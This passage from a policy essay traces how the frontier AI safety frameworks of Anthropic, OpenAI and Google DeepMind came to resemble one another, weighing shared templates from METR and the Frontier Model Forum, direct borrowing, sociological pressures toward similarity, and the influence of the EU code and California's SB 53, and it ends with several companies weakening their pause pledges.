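The companies on the Forum's board are much more alike than the rest. All six promise to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests, while only one of the other companies does, G42 from Abu Dhabi. The Forum may have helped bring this about, since Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were not yet among the companies with detailed policies in METR's August 2024 edition. But the Forum admits only companies that can show they have the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, so its members have some of the most capable models and more reason to test them thoroughly.

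The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, states that all safety frameworks set predefined thresholds. A month later, METR found capability thresholds in only nine of twelve frameworks. The Forum was also counting other kinds of threshold, which may explain the difference, but its claim is more accurate for its own members than for the industry as a whole.

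METR's counts also make policies look more alike than they are, because METR records whether a policy includes an element but not how strict that element is. For example, METR counts NVIDIA among the companies with conditions for halting development, though the passage it quotes mentions only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". OpenAI's rule for Critical models is far more definite, but METR counts the two equally.

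Another limit is that METR started with elements that all three developers already shared, so its list could not include features that only two of them had, such as the paired reports on capabilities and safeguards. The counts are therefore good evidence of a common outline, but almost no evidence against direct copying.

### Testing each element by date and by spread

Dates and other companies' frameworks can help distinguish shared templates from direct borrowing. If an outside body described an element before any developer used it, all three developers could have taken it from that body. If Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also have the element, it is probably part of a shared template. An element that only two developers share is harder to attribute to a template that everyone received.

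Each test can mislead on its own. Twelve companies might share an element because eleven copied the first, and two might share one because they had the same adviser. The tests work best together, as in the table below.

| Element | In an outside text first? | Found beyond the three? | Likeliest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds tied to safeguards | Yes, in METR's outline, which Anthropic credits | Yes, thresholds in six other policies | Template |
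| Security for model weights | Yes, in the White House commitments | Yes, in eight others | Template |
| Tests for self-replication | Yes, in the White House commitments | Yes, at the AI coding company Magic | Template |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes, in METR's outline | Yes, in five others | Template |
| Competitor clause | Yes, in METR's 2023 post | Not among METR's nine elements | Template for Anthropic, unclear for OpenAI |
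| Sixfold figure with a three-month rule | None known | Yes, at Naver | Borrowing |
| Paired reports | None known | None known | Borrowing |
| Wording on breaches | None known | None known | Borrowing |
| Manipulation as a danger | Yes, in the paper by Shevlane and colleagues | Yes, at NVIDIA | Template for the topic, borrowing for OpenAI's 2026 wording |

The most surprising result concerns the competitor clause. METR proposed one in September 2023, before Anthropic's footnote of October 2024, which looks like the origin if one compares only the three frameworks. METR feared that careful developers would slow down while careless ones continued. It suggested that a developer could keep scaling if others' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the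 authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

Anthropic kept two parts of METR's idea, the acknowledgement of overall risk and the advocacy for regulation. It did not require itself to exhaust the alternatives first or to call its own scaling unsafe, so its 2024 change of position looks like a late adoption of the idea in a weaker form. OpenAI could also have found the idea in METR's post. However, both companies' clauses apply when another developer reaches a dangerous capability without comparable safeguards, which is more specific than METR's concern about other developers' scaling. This shared detail slightly favours the view that OpenAI borrowed from Anthropic.

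Direct borrowing also seems to occur outside the three companies, even where everyone uses the same outline. Naver, a South Korean internet company, plans to test its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. Google DeepMind's FSF 1.0 used the same two numbers but applied the sixfold increase to effective compute, so Naver seems to have taken the figures and simplified the measure. The Forum's later list of intervals included the sixfold increase but not the three months.

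Microsoft's scale for weapons resembles a competitor's even more closely, using the same four grades as OpenAI's beta framework, from Low to Critical. In both, the grades rise from helping experts make a known threat, to helping them develop a novel one, to helping them develop a "highly dangerous" novel one. Microsoft also lists "tracked" capabilities, where OpenAI had tracked categories. No known template contained this scale. The two companies had run a board on model releases together, so Microsoft had an unusually good view of OpenAI's methods.

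Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" similarly recall Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, though a shared label is weaker evidence than a shared scale.

In each of these cases, the company takes its questions from a template and looks at what a competitor wrote when it needs an answer, so the two explanations are compatible. Templates explain why all three developers have a section on when to test their models, but not why Google DeepMind chose Anthropic's sixfold buffer for that section.

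### Three pressures toward similarity

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three pressures that make organisations in the same line of work more alike, even when the changes do not make them more efficient. Coercive pressure, which can be informal, comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Imitative pressure comes from uncertainty about what works, which leads organisations to copy others that seem successful. Professional pressure comes from people with similar training and networks, who carry the same ideas of good practice into different organisations.

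OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a case of coercive pressure. METR's example framework, which follows the EU code, always covers four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had no Tracked Category for loss of control or harmful manipulation, but it covered both in the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote with the code and California's law in mind. OpenAI had dropped persuasion a year earlier, so the legal requirement is a more likely reason than a new conviction about the danger.

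Google DeepMind's sixfold buffer is consistent with imitative pressure. Copying Anthropic's number gave Google DeepMind a defensible starting point on a question nobody could yet answer. But the number was a guess, and Anthropic dropped it five months later.

The threshold for biological weapons is an example of professional pressure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared six members' thresholds and found "slight variations" on a single idea, that a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. The Forum based the brief on discussions among its members' experts and the wider biosafety community. People who advise several companies and attend the same meetings can spread a definition without anyone copying a document.

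The companies agree less than the phrase "slight variations" implies. All six require the model's help to be significant, meaningful or material, but the Forum found no agreed meaning for "significant". Anthropic and OpenAI compare that help with the resources available in a fixed year, while Amazon and Meta compare it with the tools available now. The Forum's members fully agreed only that it is important to measure help for low-skilled attackers. These differences are some evidence against wholesale copying, since a company that copied a competitor's threshold would probably have copied its baseline too.

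All six thresholds also predate the Forum's published comparison, so it cannot have produced them. Earlier conversations might have, such as those through the Forum that Anthropic has credited. The Forum's board includes Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Outsiders cannot see what else the companies shared there.

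The Forum's wording also appears in work by non-members. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, begins a sentence about safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments with "Both government and industry recognized the importance of". The Forum had used the same eight words on the same subject eleven months earlier. The Oxford memo cites the Forum in the preceding sentence, so the source is easy to guess. Without that citation, a reader might have thought that two groups of experts had reached the same view independently.

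DiMaggio and Powell warned that their three pressures are hard to separate in practice, and this is true of the frameworks. The British government's request was informal coercion, but the government also used it to circulate professional advice and encourage companies to learn from one another.

### What the developers say about influence

Anthropic has been the most open about wanting others to copy it. In RSP 2.0, it described its approach as "exportable", hoped the approach would serve as a prototype for other companies and aimed to set a new industry standard. It called the policy "first-of-its-kind". These statements show that Anthropic wanted to be copied and claimed to be first, but they don't show that anyone followed. A company that presents itself as leading by example also benefits if others appear to be following it.

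In the same document, Anthropic wrote more modestly that it had designed the policy in the spirit of METR's framework and of government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US, and that the policy helped satisfy the White House and Seoul commitments. By its own description, then, Anthropic was working from other people's templates while offering the result to competitors as a model. Its acknowledgement of METR deserves more weight than its hopes for influence, because the company gained less by making it.

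OpenAI's credit to "updated frameworks from industry peers" is more persuasive for the same reason. OpenAI acknowledged that it had something to learn from competitors. But its specific credits leave out the wording on breaches, so they show that OpenAI borrowed but not how much.

Google DeepMind's references in FSF 1.0 are evenly divided between outside templates and competitors' pages, so they don't show which mattered more. By April 2026, Google DeepMind was still citing competitors' work, which now included Anthropic's document explaining how to comply with a law, SB 53.

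### Whether law now matters more than imitation

The law cannot explain the first frameworks, because all three companies published them before SB 53 or the final EU code existed. It also does not explain OpenAI's April 2025 revision well. A third draft of the EU code was available by then, and METR had used it for an earlier version of its example framework. But OpenAI removed persuasion from its list that month, which would be an odd choice if it were trying to fit a code that would treat manipulation as a major danger.

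Since mid-2025, the law has probably had more influence than imitation on which dangers the frameworks cover. Google DeepMind added manipulation and extended its treatment of misalignment in September 2025, after the final code was published, and its framework then covered all four dangers in METR's example. OpenAI filled the same gaps in its companion document eight months later. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies, including these three, had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

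The law has affected the main frameworks unevenly, however. Legal pressure shows up directly in Google DeepMind's single document, but much less in the RSP and the Preparedness Framework, because Anthropic and OpenAI put much of their legal material elsewhere. The law has made the companies' paperwork as a whole more alike than their original frameworks.

Legal texts also leave companies a lot of room to choose their own thresholds. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to thresholds, which "may include" several tiers, but it does not prescribe any tiers, so two companies could comply with thresholds that have almost nothing in common. The EU code is stricter about the form of a tier but lets each company decide where to set it. A law can therefore explain why OpenAI has a section on manipulation, but not why a sentence in that section matches Google DeepMind's.

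Lawmakers built on the voluntary frameworks, so companies can now imitate one another by complying with the law. All three developers had capability tiers in their policies before the EU required them, so a company that adds tiers to comply is adopting a competitor's design even if it has not read the competitor's framework. For future additions, matching dates and topics will be even weaker evidence of borrowing, and shared arbitrary numbers and unusual phrases will matter more.

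Neither law nor shared templates explain well why several companies weakened their pause commitments. METR's outline, the British paper and the Seoul commitments all included some form of pause, and in December 2025 eight of the twelve policies had conditions for halting development. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of them cited competitors' conduct. The EU code did not prevent this because signatories judge for themselves whether a risk is acceptable. Some of the companies may have been emboldened by seeing others retreat first, but they were also competing in the same market, and each had its own reason to weaken or withdraw its pledge.
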